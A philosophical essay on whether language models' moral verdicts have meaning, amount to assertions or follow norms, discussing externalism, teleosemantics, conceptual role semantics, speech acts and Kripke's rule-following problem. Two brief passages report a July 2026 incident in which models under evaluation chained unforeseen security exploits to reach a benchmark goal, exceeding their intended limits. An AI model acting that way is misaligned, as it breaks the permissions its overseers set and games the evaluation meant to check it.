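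Wheeler nevertheless thinks that a model's sentences can be true or false because of its designers' intentions. Suppose a father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and their bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel". The name refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. Similarly, ChatGPT's designers built it to give true answers, and its sentences are true when it works as they intended. This would be derived intentionality, as with the vending machine. The account fits some questions better than others. A company may want answers about drug doses to be true, but want answers about stolen medicine to seem reasonable to users who disagree.

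Millière and Buckner describe a more radical proposal by Jessica Pepp (2025), who drops the intention requirement. She argues from cases of involuntary reference and from young children's competence with language that mechanical repetition can pass on a name's reference. One problem is that a parrot that repeats "Peano" would also seem to refer to him, unless something else distinguishes the parrot from the model.

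Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss bibliotechnism, their name for the view that models are cultural technologies, like libraries, and that their outputs have derived meaning because they causally inherit it from text that people wrote. A model does not have to belong to a linguistic community for its outputs to have this meaning. As Mandelkern and Linzen describe the proposal, a model's words refer because the model is causally sensitive to whether its data are intelligible.

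Newly coined names are a difficulty for bibliotechnism. If a user asks a model to draw an animal out of keyboard characters and name its parts, the model may invent a name, which has no earlier reference to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald respond with interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them is the most workable way to explain its behaviour. A model could then have the intention needed to introduce a name. Pepp suggests that it might need only a more primitive ability to have a particular thing in mind. Both replies lose some of the appeal of inheritance, which seemed to require nothing mental. The problem does not arise for an old word like "wrong", but it would arise if a model coined a term for some neglected kind of unfairness.

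Some critics would rather not rely on Kripke. Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial and proposes an alternative inspired by J. L. Austin, who studied what people do with words. Koch (2025) replies to Green in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* and defends the Kripkean account.

### The meaning of words and the content of thoughts

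Philosophers have separate theories of how mental states come to be about things and of how words do, so a model might fail the tests for mental intentionality and still use words meaningfully. A public language already has meaning before any particular speaker uses it, and using it may therefore require less than having thoughts of one's own.

Gareth Evans's account of names distinguishes the producers of a naming practice from its consumers. Aristotle's friends were producers, since they met him and could add to the information people associated with his name. Everyone alive today is a consumer who depends on those producers but can still use the name to refer to Aristotle. A language model could be a consumer too, since it has absorbed much of the information that people associate with names. Unlike a person, it would be a consumer of every name it uses, at least if it has learned only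 from text.

Evans still required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly to settle which practice they are using when a name has several bearers. Eliot Michaelson has suggested that later events, including the rest of the conversation, can settle what a word referred to. This might help if a model writes "A bat is stuck in the window" and then adds that it flapped all night, since the continuation favours reading "bat" as the animal. It does not help if the model stops after the first sentence.

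Ruth Millikan gives speakers' intentions even less weight. In her view, a linguistic form survives because it does something useful for speakers and hearers. People keep making statements, for example, partly because statements often give hearers true beliefs. Each use of a word belongs to a lineage of such uses whatever the speaker has in mind, but an ant's trail does not, because the usefulness of words does not explain why the ant crawled that way. A word's usefulness does help to explain why people wrote it where they did, and so why a model reproduces it in similar places.

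Evans's distinction between producers and consumers is harder to apply to "wrong" than to "Aristotle", because it isn't clear who the producers are. They might be people who have been wronged, or anyone who has had to work out what to do. If a model is only a consumer of their practice, it resembles a man who condemns whatever his neighbours condemn. He uses "wrong" meaningfully, but he may not be exercising any judgement of his own. Millikan's account is more flexible, because a word can have a function without naming anything. Perhaps "wrong" has survived because it helps people discourage certain acts and agree on whom to blame, and a model's use of the word could inherit that function.

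### What the use of "wrong" traces back to

The name "Peano" traces back to a man whom somebody named, but it is much less clear what "wrong" traces back to. An adult may have pointed at a theft and called it wrong, but pointing does not settle whether the word refers to the taking, the resulting loss or the breach of a rule. Deferring to experts does not help much either, because no group settles what "wrong" refers to in the way that botanists settle what "elm" refers to for people who cannot recognise elms.

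Richard Boyd and some other philosophers have nonetheless extended externalism to moral words. On Boyd's view, "good" refers to whatever natural property causally regulates people's use of the word over time, roughly as H2O regulates the use of "water". Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons responded in the early 1990s with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth.

The inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth use "right" and "wrong" much as we do, to assess conduct, and they generally try to avoid what they call wrong. But if our use of the words ultimately responds to the consequences of acts, while theirs responds to duties that hold whatever the consequences, then on Boyd's view "wrong" refers to different properties on the two planets. An Earthling might say that stealing the medicine was not wrong, since it saved the child, and a Twin Earthling might say that it was wrong, since it broke a duty.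 Boyd's view implies that both could be speaking truly, just as an Earthling can truly say that H2O is "water" and a Twin Earther can truly say that it is not.

Horgan and Timmons think this gets the moral case badly wrong. The two speakers seem to disagree about the theft, and they can only disagree if they mean the same thing by "wrong". If so, what causally regulates the use of a moral word does not determine its meaning. The argument relies on an intuition about an imaginary language, and Janice Dowell objects that English speakers' intuitions are poor evidence of what its words mean. Even so, it is hard to interpret the exchange about the medicine as only a misunderstanding.

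Language models make the thought experiment more realistic, because their training text comes from many communities. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once and that this may make its reference indeterminate, although they think the same is true of people on a smaller scale. This variety hardly affects "Peano", since nearly every chain of use leads to the same man. The chains for "wrong" run through religious law, advice columns, court judgments and arguments about consequences, where the word may track different properties. If a model's words got their meaning only by inheritance, there might be no fact about which of these properties its "wrong" refers to.

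"Unfair" is slightly easier because its uses have a more definite pattern. People mostly apply it to unequal treatment that lacks a good reason, but they disagree about which reasons are good. If a pharmacist serves the sickest customers first, someone who has queued for an hour may think this is unfair, and past uses of the word do not obviously settle whether that customer is right.

What "wrong" refers to affects whether a model's verdict is true, but even a definite referent would not explain why the model outputs the word on a particular occasion. The word's history affects the output only through the model's weights.

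### Content from selection

Teleosemantics explains content in terms of function. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped animals with hearts survive and reproduce. Similarly, a frog's nerve cells respond to flies and sometimes to bees, but their function is to detect flies, because the cells persisted through catching flies that fed the frog's ancestors. When a bee sets them off, the frog misrepresents the bee as a fly. The history of selection determines what counts as correct, without any need for an interpreter.

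Learning can also select internal states by strengthening those that contribute to success. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (final version 2026), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière use this idea to argue that language models can have states that are about the world. They distinguish referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the world, from other things that researchers call grounding. Harnad's proposal, for example, connects words with sensory representations, but what makes those representations about anything still needs to be explained.

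Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding. A state must carry information about something in the world, and training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system succeed. Models can meet the first condition indirectly, because people write about what they see and do, and their texts contain information about it. Human knowledge of quarks and ancient cities also depends on long chains of instruments and testimony, although people have direct contact with much else.

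The selection condition is harder to meet. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, which looks like a task about language alone, so Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument appeals to post-training. If raters prefer accurate answers about safe doses of a drug, the model's success depends on facts about the world, in this case the drug's real effects. A state that carries information about those effects will help the model satisfy the raters, and training will tend to preserve it for that reason. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that prediction alone may be enough in restricted domains such as board games, where models like Othello-GPT learn to track the pieces.

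Teleosemantics explains a state's content by what the state was selected to do, so a fluent system may lack the history needed for meaning. The theory can therefore let much depend on post-training, even though models already wrote impressive text before it, and that text made people wonder whether models' outputs had meaning. It can also accept a sceptic's point that a model trained on an elaborate but meaningless artificial language would become good at predicting that language. In a 2026 comment on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière also note that post-training has become increasingly central to what models can do.

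Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of their comment, raised a different difficulty. Engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour, and in both cases people judge what counts as success. Teleosemantics might allow that a controller has some very limited content. Human selection also does not show that the content is merely derived. A sheepdog's ability to spot a stray sheep belongs to the dog, even though breeders selected for it. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

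Selection is less promising for "wrong" than for facts about drugs. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers about moral cases and prefer the morally better answer in 980 of them. A state that tracks wrongness would do as well on those 980 as one that tracks the raters' disapproval, but on the other 20, training rewards the state that tracks disapproval. On this account, the state's function would seem to be to track disapproval, and a model that repeated the raters' moral mistakes would not be misrepresenting anything.

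Raters also make factual mistakes, but developers can use clinical evidence to correct mistakes about a drug. They have no such reference for moral verdicts about stolen medicine. They can write down moral principles and reward answers that follow them, but then a state's function might be to track those principles.

It is more plausible that training gives models states about some of the features that make acts wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière list harmlessness among the norms of post-training, and whether an answer helps someone to poison a neighbour depends on facts about poison. Training could therefore select states that are about harm or deception. It could also select a state that tracks who received less than others, which would cover the descriptive part of "unfair". It is harder to see how training could select a state for tracking whether the difference was justified rather than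 whether raters thought it was.

Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the further possibility that the content of a model's states does not match human concepts. A state that researchers label "wrong" might track a mixture of harm, rudeness and legal risk that has no name in English. The state could still help select the verdict, but an explanation that described it as representing wrongness would be inaccurate.

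### Content from conceptual role

According to conceptual role semantics, a concept's meaning comes from its place in a network of inferences. Piantadosi and Hill propose this kind of account for "justice". They also mention "perpetual motion machine", a phrase people understand although no such machine exists.

This theory has trouble with names. Luke connects "Peano" with the proof that arithmetic is incomplete, so the name's role in his thinking picks out Gödel, even though the name refers to Peano. "Water" had the same role on Earth and Twin Earth but referred to different liquids. The theory may fit moral words better, because their role seems to matter more than what they are causally linked to. On both Earth and Moral Twin Earth, people who judge an act wrong conclude that there is a reason not to do it and that the person who did it may deserve blame, which an excuse can reduce. If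 that shared role gives "wrong" the same meaning on both planets, their inhabitants can disagree about the theft, as Horgan and Timmons think they do.

The same would apply to two models, one trained only on text by people who judge acts by their consequences and the other only on text by people who stress duties. If both learned the usual inferences from "wrong", conceptual role semantics would imply that their opposite verdicts about the medicine conflict. An account based only on causal history might imply that the verdicts were about different things.

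The word "unfair" also has a role in many inferences. If Ana takes the last dose of a medicine although Ben is sicker and has waited longer, people may call this unfair to Ben and expect Ana to apologise. They may judge her less harshly if they learn that she didn't know about him, and they will probably withdraw the charge if they learn that he gave her the dose. People often write out inferences like these, so a model has many chances to learn them from text.

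Ned Block, who developed a leading version of conceptual role semantics, questioned whether a concept's role is its content or only helps to determine it. Millière and Buckner explain that the theory also has difficulty deriving truth conditions from a pattern of inferences. Someone may know everything that follows from calling an act wrong without knowing what would make that claim true. Another difficulty is holism, since if meaning depends on the whole network of inferences, a change anywhere might change every meaning. Further training alters a model's weights, so a model that called an act "wrong" last month and calls it "justified" today might have changed what it means by these words instead of its verdict. Defenders can reply that similar roles are enough for the same meaning, but they then need to say how similar.

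Millière and Buckner put most weight on the point that the statistical links a model learns may only simulate inferential roles. The word "wrong" often appears near both "apologise" and "police", but someone who says that lying to a friend was wrong is committed to there being some reason against it, not to calling the police. If a model's writing reflected this difference, that would be good evidence that it had learned more than which words occur together, but it would not show that the model takes on the commitment.

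Block's original version also required concepts to connect perception with behaviour, and text-only models lack straightforward counterparts of either. The connection with behaviour matters especially for moral words. Ralph Wedgwood has argued that the meaning of some moral terms lies in their role in practical reasoning, so that judging one act better than another commits a person to preferring it. A model that only outputs the word "wrong" has at most the verbal part of such a role. A model that operates a pharmacy's ordering system comes closer to the practical part if it cancels an order because it has classified the order as theft.

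### Content without belief, understanding or endorsement

Even if one of these accounts is correct and a model's output "wrong" is about wrongness, the model may not believe that the theft was wrong. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein that there is a good case that models have internal representations, but that it is debatable whether these are beliefs, partly because outputs vary so much from prompt to prompt.

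Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a belief-like state should track the truth, be consistent with other such states, work the same way across subjects and guide the model's output. In related experiments, they tested classifiers meant to detect from a model's internal activity whether it represented a statement as true. The classifiers did worse than chance on negated versions of the statements used in training, so they had probably learned to detect something that merely accompanied truth. Checking whether a state tracks the truth is even harder for moral statements, since researchers would need to know which verdicts are true.

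The probability of a word is also different from confidence in a proposition, as Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street point out. In the earlier invented example, the model gave "justified" a probability of 69%. This might reflect how often writers choose that word over "acceptable" or "right", and it does not mean that the model is 69% confident that the theft was justified.

Content does not require understanding. A person can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. This makes the externalist argument attractive for models, but it also limits what the argument can establish, because a model's "wrong" could refer to wrongness even if the model had no grasp of why anyone should avoid wrong acts.

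Producing a meaningful sentence does not require endorsing it. A court interpreter who translates a witness's words as "what he did was wrong" is not judging anyone. A model that writes a villain's speech may output "stealing the medicine was right", and the sentence can mean the same thing as it would in an essay on ethics. All three accounts could explain how the sentence has that meaning, but none of them establishes that the model accepts it, whether in the speech or in the essay.

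## Whether a model takes part in a social context or only processes descriptions of one

Whether a meaningful moral sentence is somebody's moral judgement depends partly on social context, including who says it to whom and what each of them can then expect of the other.

### One sentence from a friend, a judge and a chatbot

Suppose Daniel sells his late father's house for £260,000, tells his sister Ruth that it sold for £200,000 and keeps the difference. A friend, a judge and a chatbot each tell him, "You should not have lied to her."

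The friend is reproaching Daniel. She knows both siblings, and he can expect her to be cooler towards him until he puts things right. He can also answer back. If she too has lied to Ruth, he may ask what gives her the right to criticise him, although her lies don't make the sentence false.

The judge says the words while ruling on Ruth's claim to her share of the money. Bringing up the judge's own lies does not help Daniel, but he can appeal, and if he loses he has to pay. The judge's authority comes from her office and covers only the case before her. If she repeats the words at a dinner party, they have no legal effect.

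The chatbot produces the sentence after Daniel has typed in his side of the story. Ruth isn't there to correct him, and nothing happens to him unless he acts on the reply. He could tell the chatbot to answer as a judge, but no court would enforce the result. He also has to supply everything that the friend already knows, and if he leaves out the missing £60,000, the chatbot will judge a more innocent lie. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, uses the term "context frustration" for the paradox that users in such exchanges supply more and more context while contextual understanding breaks down. They have to create the conditions for a conversation both for the model and for themselves.

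### What a speaker does with the words

J. L. Austin distinguished several acts that a speaker performs in saying something. Green explains them with the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka", which means "the dog barks". Someone who says it without knowing what it means, but treats the first word as a noun and the second as a verb, performs a phatic act, and other people can quote him word for word. If he knows the meaning, he also performs a locutionary act, and they can report that he said that the dog barks. An actor on stage performs both acts. An illocutionary act also requires the speaker to commit himself, for example by claiming that the dog barks. Dust that happens to settle in the shape of these letters involves none of these acts, because grammar had no influence on where it fell.

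Daniel's friend and the judge perform the same phatic and locutionary acts. Their illocutionary acts differ, since the friend reproaches him and the judge rules against him. Relationship and authority matter mainly at the illocutionary level.

Green argues that language models perform at least phatic acts, because there is strong evidence that they acquire sophisticated grammatical competence. If so, "lied" in the chatbot's reply is a real word with its usual meaning, whether or not the model grasps that meaning. Green takes no position on whether models also perform locutionary or illocutionary acts, so the argument does not establish that the chatbot reproaches anyone. The argument also depends on the premise that sensitivity to grammar is enough for a phatic act. Austin's definition requires a speaker to utter words "as conforming to" a grammar, and a sceptic could take this to mean more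 than producing output that grammar has shaped.

### Arguments that models cannot assert anything

Most of the debate concerns assertion, the illocutionary act of claiming that something is so. The friend's reproach includes the claims that Daniel lied and that this was wrong, so a system that could not assert presumably could not reproach anyone.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, cite Reto Gubelmann among the philosophers who object that assertion requires intentions and that chatbots have none. On this view, speaking is a kind of action, and an action has to serve some goal of the agent's own. A friend who gives someone terrible advice might be mistaken or might want to hurt them, but according to the objection, a chatbot that gives the same advice has simply malfunctioned. The objection depends on the premise that a goal put into a system by designers or training is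 not the system's own. People get many of their goals from parents and teachers, so a goal's origin alone cannot determine whether it is one's own. Defenders of the objection can reply that every living thing also works to keep itself alive, a goal no designer gave it. This reply concerns how present models work and would not rule out a future machine that could speak.

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen argues that language models cannot perform speech acts because these require theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. Tiehen considers theory of mind a causal theory. Drawing on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Tiehen holds that models cannot learn or understand causal relations, and therefore lack theory of mind.

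The premise about causal relations looks vulnerable. *Asymmetric Communication* describes an incident from July 2026 in which models under evaluation chained unforeseen security exploits to reach a benchmark goal. They could hardly have done this without information about which steps bring about which results. The requirement of a theory of mind may also exclude too many human speakers. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, gives the example of a two-year-old who points at a cookie, says "want", and makes herself understood without forming complicated intentions about what her listener will recognise.

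Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, bases cooperative speech on the relationship between the speakers. A cooperative speaker has what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. This respect calls for respect in return, and someone who benefits from it without returning it is "mooching". But people don't owe present-day models such respect, so Almotahari infers that the models do not have it for people, and therefore cannot be cooperative speakers or make assertions.

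Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller ask why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, given that passengers learn the same thing from both. Almotahari thinks that the computer passes on knowledge in a different way, perhaps as a reliable clock does. This view seems right about Daniel's friend, whose words carry weight partly because she cares about getting things right for him. It fits the judge less well, since her ruling stands even if she is indifferent to Daniel. One could also reverse the argument and say that if a model does reliably take account of what users want from a conversation, perhaps the users owe it something after all.

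*AI assertion*, by Butlin and Viebahn, argues that a speaker can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are. Butlin and Viebahn think that models with only pretraining fail this test but that some fine-tuned models may pass it. They also require that the people a speaker deals with can sanction it. Williams and Bayne explain that this means others keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings makes models sensitive to those assessments. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current models are conscious or care about anything, so they doubt that losing credibility could be bad for a model.

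One argument compares a language model to a thermometer that has a button for users to press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to complaints, yet nobody would say that its users had penalised it. By contrast, a friend who wrongly accused Daniel of lying could lose his trust and would presumably mind. This argument is harder to answer than the others because it does not depend on how well models reason or converse.

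### The edge of assertion

Williams and Bayne take these objections seriously but think that outright denial ignores too much of what chatbots do. Chatbots appear to switch between asking questions, issuing warnings, telling stories and stating facts. Researchers complain that a model "hallucinates" when it presents a falsehood as fact, but worry less about false sentences in a requested short story. Chatbots also defend and explain what they have written, and withdraw it when challenged, though far from perfectly.

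Williams and Bayne propose an intermediate category, proto-assertion. Their example is a toddler who says "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She may have a confused idea of what a zoo is, little understanding of other minds and only a rudimentary grasp of the rules about telling the truth, but she is on the way to making assertions. Williams and Bayne place chatbots in the same category, with a different mixture of abilities. They think, for instance, that models may partly understand "wrong", because this concept depends more on inferences than on the senses. The verdict on Daniel's lie would then be partly the model's own, much as "that's not fair" is partly a small child's own judgement.

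The proposal assumes that assertion comes in degrees. Green and Jan Michel have questioned this, saying that promising, asserting, appointing and betting are qualitative notions. The examples of the friend and the judge suggest that each side may be right about different acts. Reproach may come in degrees, since a child can make a halting attempt at one that we would hesitate to classify. But a ruling either binds Daniel or does not, and greater skill with legal language brings a chatbot no closer to binding him.

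### Speaking for somebody else

A model's words might instead belong to a person or organisation behind it. Philip Nickel compares machine speech to that of an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She speaks, but the request is her father's and he is responsible for it. Green and Michel describe a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and endorses its outputs in advance. If Daniel's chatbot is a proxy of this kind, the reproach comes from the company that developed or deployed it.

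Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no clear equivalent of the father. Nobody at the company has heard of Daniel and Ruth, and the company has probably not endorsed what its system may write about them. They also report a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. Someone who reads out another person's script asserts nothing herself, while a spokesperson with more freedom makes assertions about what her employer thinks but needs the understanding and intentions that sceptics deny to models. The proxy account therefore works best where an institution has already agreed to endorse the outputs, as the police department has.

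*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that proxy accounts cannot settle who is responsible for what a chatbot tells a particular person. If Daniel follows the chatbot's advice and Ruth stops speaking to him, he may feel that whoever advised him owes him an explanation, and the chatbot itself seems the best candidate. That leaves a choice between denying that chatbots speak and broadening the notion of responsibility to include them.

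Fintan Mallory avoids this choice by treating conversations with chatbots as make-believe. On his account, Daniel pretends that he is talking to someone who can make assertions, as a child pretends that a cardboard box is a fire engine. The reproach then belongs to a fictional character, so no actual speaker has judged him. Williams and Bayne reply that this makes a chatbot the same kind of thing as a calculator, though a better prop.

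### The receiver's part

Enzo Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* starts with the receiver of a message. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann described communication as a combination of three selections. Information is whatever someone picks out as worth communicating, and the utterance is the choice of words and tone. The receiver makes the third selection, understanding, by distinguishing what the message says from the act of conveying it and interpreting the message in light of earlier expectations. Communication requires this understanding, but the receiver doesn't need access to the sender's mind or to interpret the message as the sender intended.

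The sociologist Elena Esposito extended this account to algorithms. She argues that people can communicate with an algorithm if its outputs seem to them neither fully predictable nor random, because such outputs give them something to interpret. The chatbot's reply focuses on Daniel's lie rather than the money, and uses "should not have" where a gentler reply might have used "may come to regret". Daniel completes the communication when he takes the reply as a reproach, as advice, or as a summary of what most people would think.

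Luhmann did not try to explain what makes an utterance correct or gives it authority. Fenoglio adds that only humans supply correctness and authority in exchanges with language models. Humans decide whether an output is correct and bear responsibility for it, and an output that nobody takes up has no standing. Fenoglio relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that speakers keep track of one another's commitments. On this account, the moral judgement is Daniel's if he accepts the verdict and acts on it, and nobody's if he closes the window without reading the reply. More capable models would make no difference, because they would still lack a position in which others can challenge them and hold them to what they have said.

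On Luhmann's theory, the friend's reproach also communicates nothing until Daniel understands it, but she has judged him even if he isn't listening. The theory therefore explains when communication takes place better than it explains whose judgement it is. Fenoglio distinguishes the friend from the chatbot by a further claim about position, which does not follow from Luhmann's theory. Daniel's interpretation, like the pretence behind ersatz meaning, comes after the chatbot has produced the sentence, so it can't explain why the chatbot produced it.

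### Participation relative to a theory of language

Leighton thinks it is a mistake to ask whether models really take part in linguistic practice as if there were a single standard. The answer depends on the theory of language. The philosopher Paul Grice held that a speaker means something by intending to affect an audience, partly through the audience's recognition of that intention. If linguistic competence requires such intentions, models lack it. It is disputed whether models qualify under theories that require causal links to the world or a history of selection.

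Models do take part in a social context, according to a theory that considers only how utterances help people coordinate. In Leighton's example, a user asks what Paris is known for, receives an answer about the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, and explains that he meant Paris, Texas. The model apologises and describes the town's replica Eiffel Tower. It has responded to the user, repaired a misunderstanding and corrected its answer. Leighton recommends starting from these abilities, which proponents of every theory can recognise, and adding further requirements only when a particular purpose requires them.

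One such requirement is responsibility. Leighton calls models norm-sensitive because training makes them adjust their outputs to norms. But Leighton denies that they are norm-responsible, which would involve recognising themselves as bound by those norms. The chatbot's sentence can function as a commitment in the conversation, since Daniel can question it and draw conclusions from it, but the commitment itself belongs to people. Developers are responsible for how they trained the model, deployers for where they use it, and users for how far they rely on it.

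This division of responsibility does not settle who judged Daniel. A carmaker is responsible for faulty brakes without having asserted anything, and a developer could likewise be responsible for a harmful verdict that the developer did not make. Leighton is also less flexible about responsibility than about participation, and treats self-awareness as a difference in kind between a tool and a responsible agent. But that requirement seems to depend on a theory too. Courts, for example, hold companies liable without first establishing that a company is self-aware.

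### Systems with a memory, a role and people who answer back

It is easiest to deny that a model takes part in a social context when the example is a single exchange with a stranger. Suppose instead that a mediation service assigns an AI assistant to help Daniel and Ruth settle their dispute. The assistant keeps a record of several months of conversations, and both siblings can read its assessments and reply to them. One day Daniel writes, "In March you told me that lying about the price didn't matter."

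| Condition | Whether the assistant meets it |
|---|---|
| It corrects and clarifies its answers when people object | Yes, though not reliably |
| Earlier conversations affect its replies | Yes, when the system puts the record into the model's input |
| Its role has effects on real people | Yes, because the service and the siblings act on its assessments |
| It treats earlier verdicts as commitments of its own | No, according to Leighton |
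| It has something to lose if people stop trusting it | There is little reason to think so, according to Butlin and Viebahn |
| It is accountable for its verdicts | No, according to Fenoglio and Leighton, who hold people accountable |

A system prompt that calls the assistant a mediator becomes true once the service and the siblings treat it as one, but the model receives the same text either way. If engineers copied the whole record into a test with no real Daniel or Ruth, the model would compute the same probabilities for its next verdict. Real participation therefore affects the choice of verdict only through the text the model receives and the human ratings that shaped its training. It affects the verdict's consequences much more, since no family has to live with a verdict given in the test. A human mediator who couldn't tell that the siblings were invented would also respond as if they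 were real, so the thought experiment alone doesn't show that the assistant isn't taking part.

Leighton argues that memory does not give a model commitments, because "retrieval is not ownership". The stored text is one more influence on the next answer, so the assistant may repeat its verdict from March or contradict it without any pressure to explain the change. Leighton thinks written reasoning does not create commitments either, because a model can reason its way to one answer about a dilemma and, after a reset, to the opposite answer without noticing a conflict. But a reset removes the record of the earlier answer, and a friend who had forgotten her advice wouldn't notice a conflict either.

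A fairer test would leave the record in place and see whether the assistant defends what it told Daniel in March, withdraws it or explains what has changed. Leighton argues from how current systems' memory works that they would fall short, and reports no results from such a test. Leighton could also dismiss a good result as further norm-sensitivity, so it is unclear what behaviour would count as owning a verdict.

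Fenoglio holds that no behaviour would be enough to make a model a participant in a social context. Systems that are given roles and left to negotiate coordinate under procedures that people designed. The models in the July 2026 incident went beyond their intended limits, but people had set the goal and the permissions, and human institutions answered for the breach. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system a position of its own. The mediation service could start by hearing complaints against the assistant and, if they were justified, withdrawing it from family disputes, much as it might suspend a human mediator. But a suspended human mediator would lose income and reputation, whereas the service would bear the cost of withdrawing the assistant.

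## Whether a model can follow a norm

If the mediation assistant calls Daniel's lie wrong whenever anyone asks, and judges similar lies similarly, its verdicts conform to a norm against lying. To follow the norm, the assistant would also have to give those verdicts because of it. There would have to be a fact about which norm it was following, and such a fact is hard to find even in the case of people.

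### From "plus" to "wrong"

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that a rule does not seem to determine any course of action, because every course of action agrees with the rule on some interpretation. In 1982 Kripke turned this into a sceptical argument about arithmetic, which Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply to language models. A woman who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

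x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has done so far fits both addition and quus. If she meant quus by "plus", she should now answer 5 to 68 + 57. The sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 is 125 and asks only what makes it true that she meant addition.

"Wrong" raises the same problem. Suppose no theft a model has encountered, in training or in use, involved more than 5,000 thieves. We can define an act as "quwrong" if it is wrong and done by up to 5,000 people, or if it is not wrong and done by more. All the model's past verdicts fit both words. If a crowd of 6,000 loots a pharmacy for profit, the looting is wrong but not quwrong, and the model's past verdicts do not show which word it has been using. The number is arbitrary, since past cases always have some feature in common that a new case could lack.

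Nobody seriously proposes quwrong, but people do hold rival moral rules. One rule might permit theft whenever it saves a life, and another only when it saves a particular person whom the thief can identify. Both permit stealing medicine for a dying child, but only the first permits stealing to fund vaccinations that will certainly save somebody, although nobody can know whom. A long list of sensible verdicts could fit both rules.

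One reply appeals to the model's dispositions. Its weights determine a probability of "wrong" for every prompt it can process, including the vaccination case, so its dispositions cover cases that its record does not. Barman and colleagues answer that the sceptic can ask again whether the disposition is one for plus or for quus. A more serious difficulty is that dispositions include mistakes. Suppose a model condemns the looters, except when the prompt misspells "pharmacy". Both responses belong to its dispositions, so calling the second a mistake requires a standard from outside them. Likewise, if it outputs "justified" in 69% of runs and "wrong" in 31%, the percentages do not show which runs are mistakes. *The Vector Grounding Problem* would look for the standard in what training selected the model's states to do.

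Barman and colleagues also found that models trained on addition were almost perfect on sums of the lengths used in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. They take this to be what the plus/quus problem predicts. The collapse is evidence of limited competence, but Kripke's argument makes no prediction about performance. It would apply equally to a model that never made an error, and people who lose track of a 50-digit sum still mean addition by "plus".

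Developers can also write the rule down, and some train models on a document of principles called a constitution. But a principle that permits theft when "necessary" to save a life doesn't settle whether theft is necessary when a slower, legal option would probably work. A further rule for applying "necessary" would also contain words that need interpreting, so the view that following a rule always means consulting an explicit one, which Brandom calls "regulism", leads to an infinite regress.

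People face these difficulties too. A person has made a finite number of moral judgements, her dispositions include slips and prejudices, and she has to interpret any principle she recites to herself. She could feel certain that she means addition even if she meant quus. That a model's weights do not single out one rule is therefore no reason to deny that it can follow a norm, because a complete map of a human brain would presumably not single one out either.

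*Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) explains that, on Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein answers by looking to public practice and shared standards of correction instead of private mental facts. If the woman answers 5, other people will correct her, and if she persists, they will stop treating her as someone who means addition. Barman and colleagues think this separates speakers from models, because people in an ongoing practice hold a speaker to a rule, while a test only compares a model with a fixed record of past judgements. That is true of tests, but users also correct models in conversation.

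The appeal to community agreement works better for "plus" than for "wrong". Almost everyone agrees that the sum is 125, whereas competent speakers disagree about the vaccinations. If the correct use of "wrong" were whatever the community accepts, an early opponent of slavery in a slaveholding society would have been misusing the word. An account of moral norms has to allow that a whole community can be mistaken.

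### Regularities, sanctions and commitments

Robert Brandom developed such an account in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He opposes "regularism", the view that a norm is only a regularity in behaviour. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) comes close to this view when it describes rules as models of consistencies that people observe in behaviour. According to *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024), Brandom objects that regularism may lose the distinction between what people do and what they ought to do. If everyone in a firm inflates their expenses, inflating them is the regularity, and regularism cannot explain why it is incorrect. Regularism also faces the problem of quus, because any pattern of behaviour fits many regularities.

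Punishments can be mistaken, which is a problem for the view that a norm exists where people punish departures from it. On this view, inflating expenses is incorrect because the firm's accountants penalise it, but accountants can penalise the wrong person. If a correct penalty is whatever penalty accountants regularly impose, the view is still a form of regularism, applied to penalties rather than to the behaviour being penalised. If a correct penalty is one that auditors would not penalise the accountants for imposing, the same question arises about the auditors, and the regress has no natural end.

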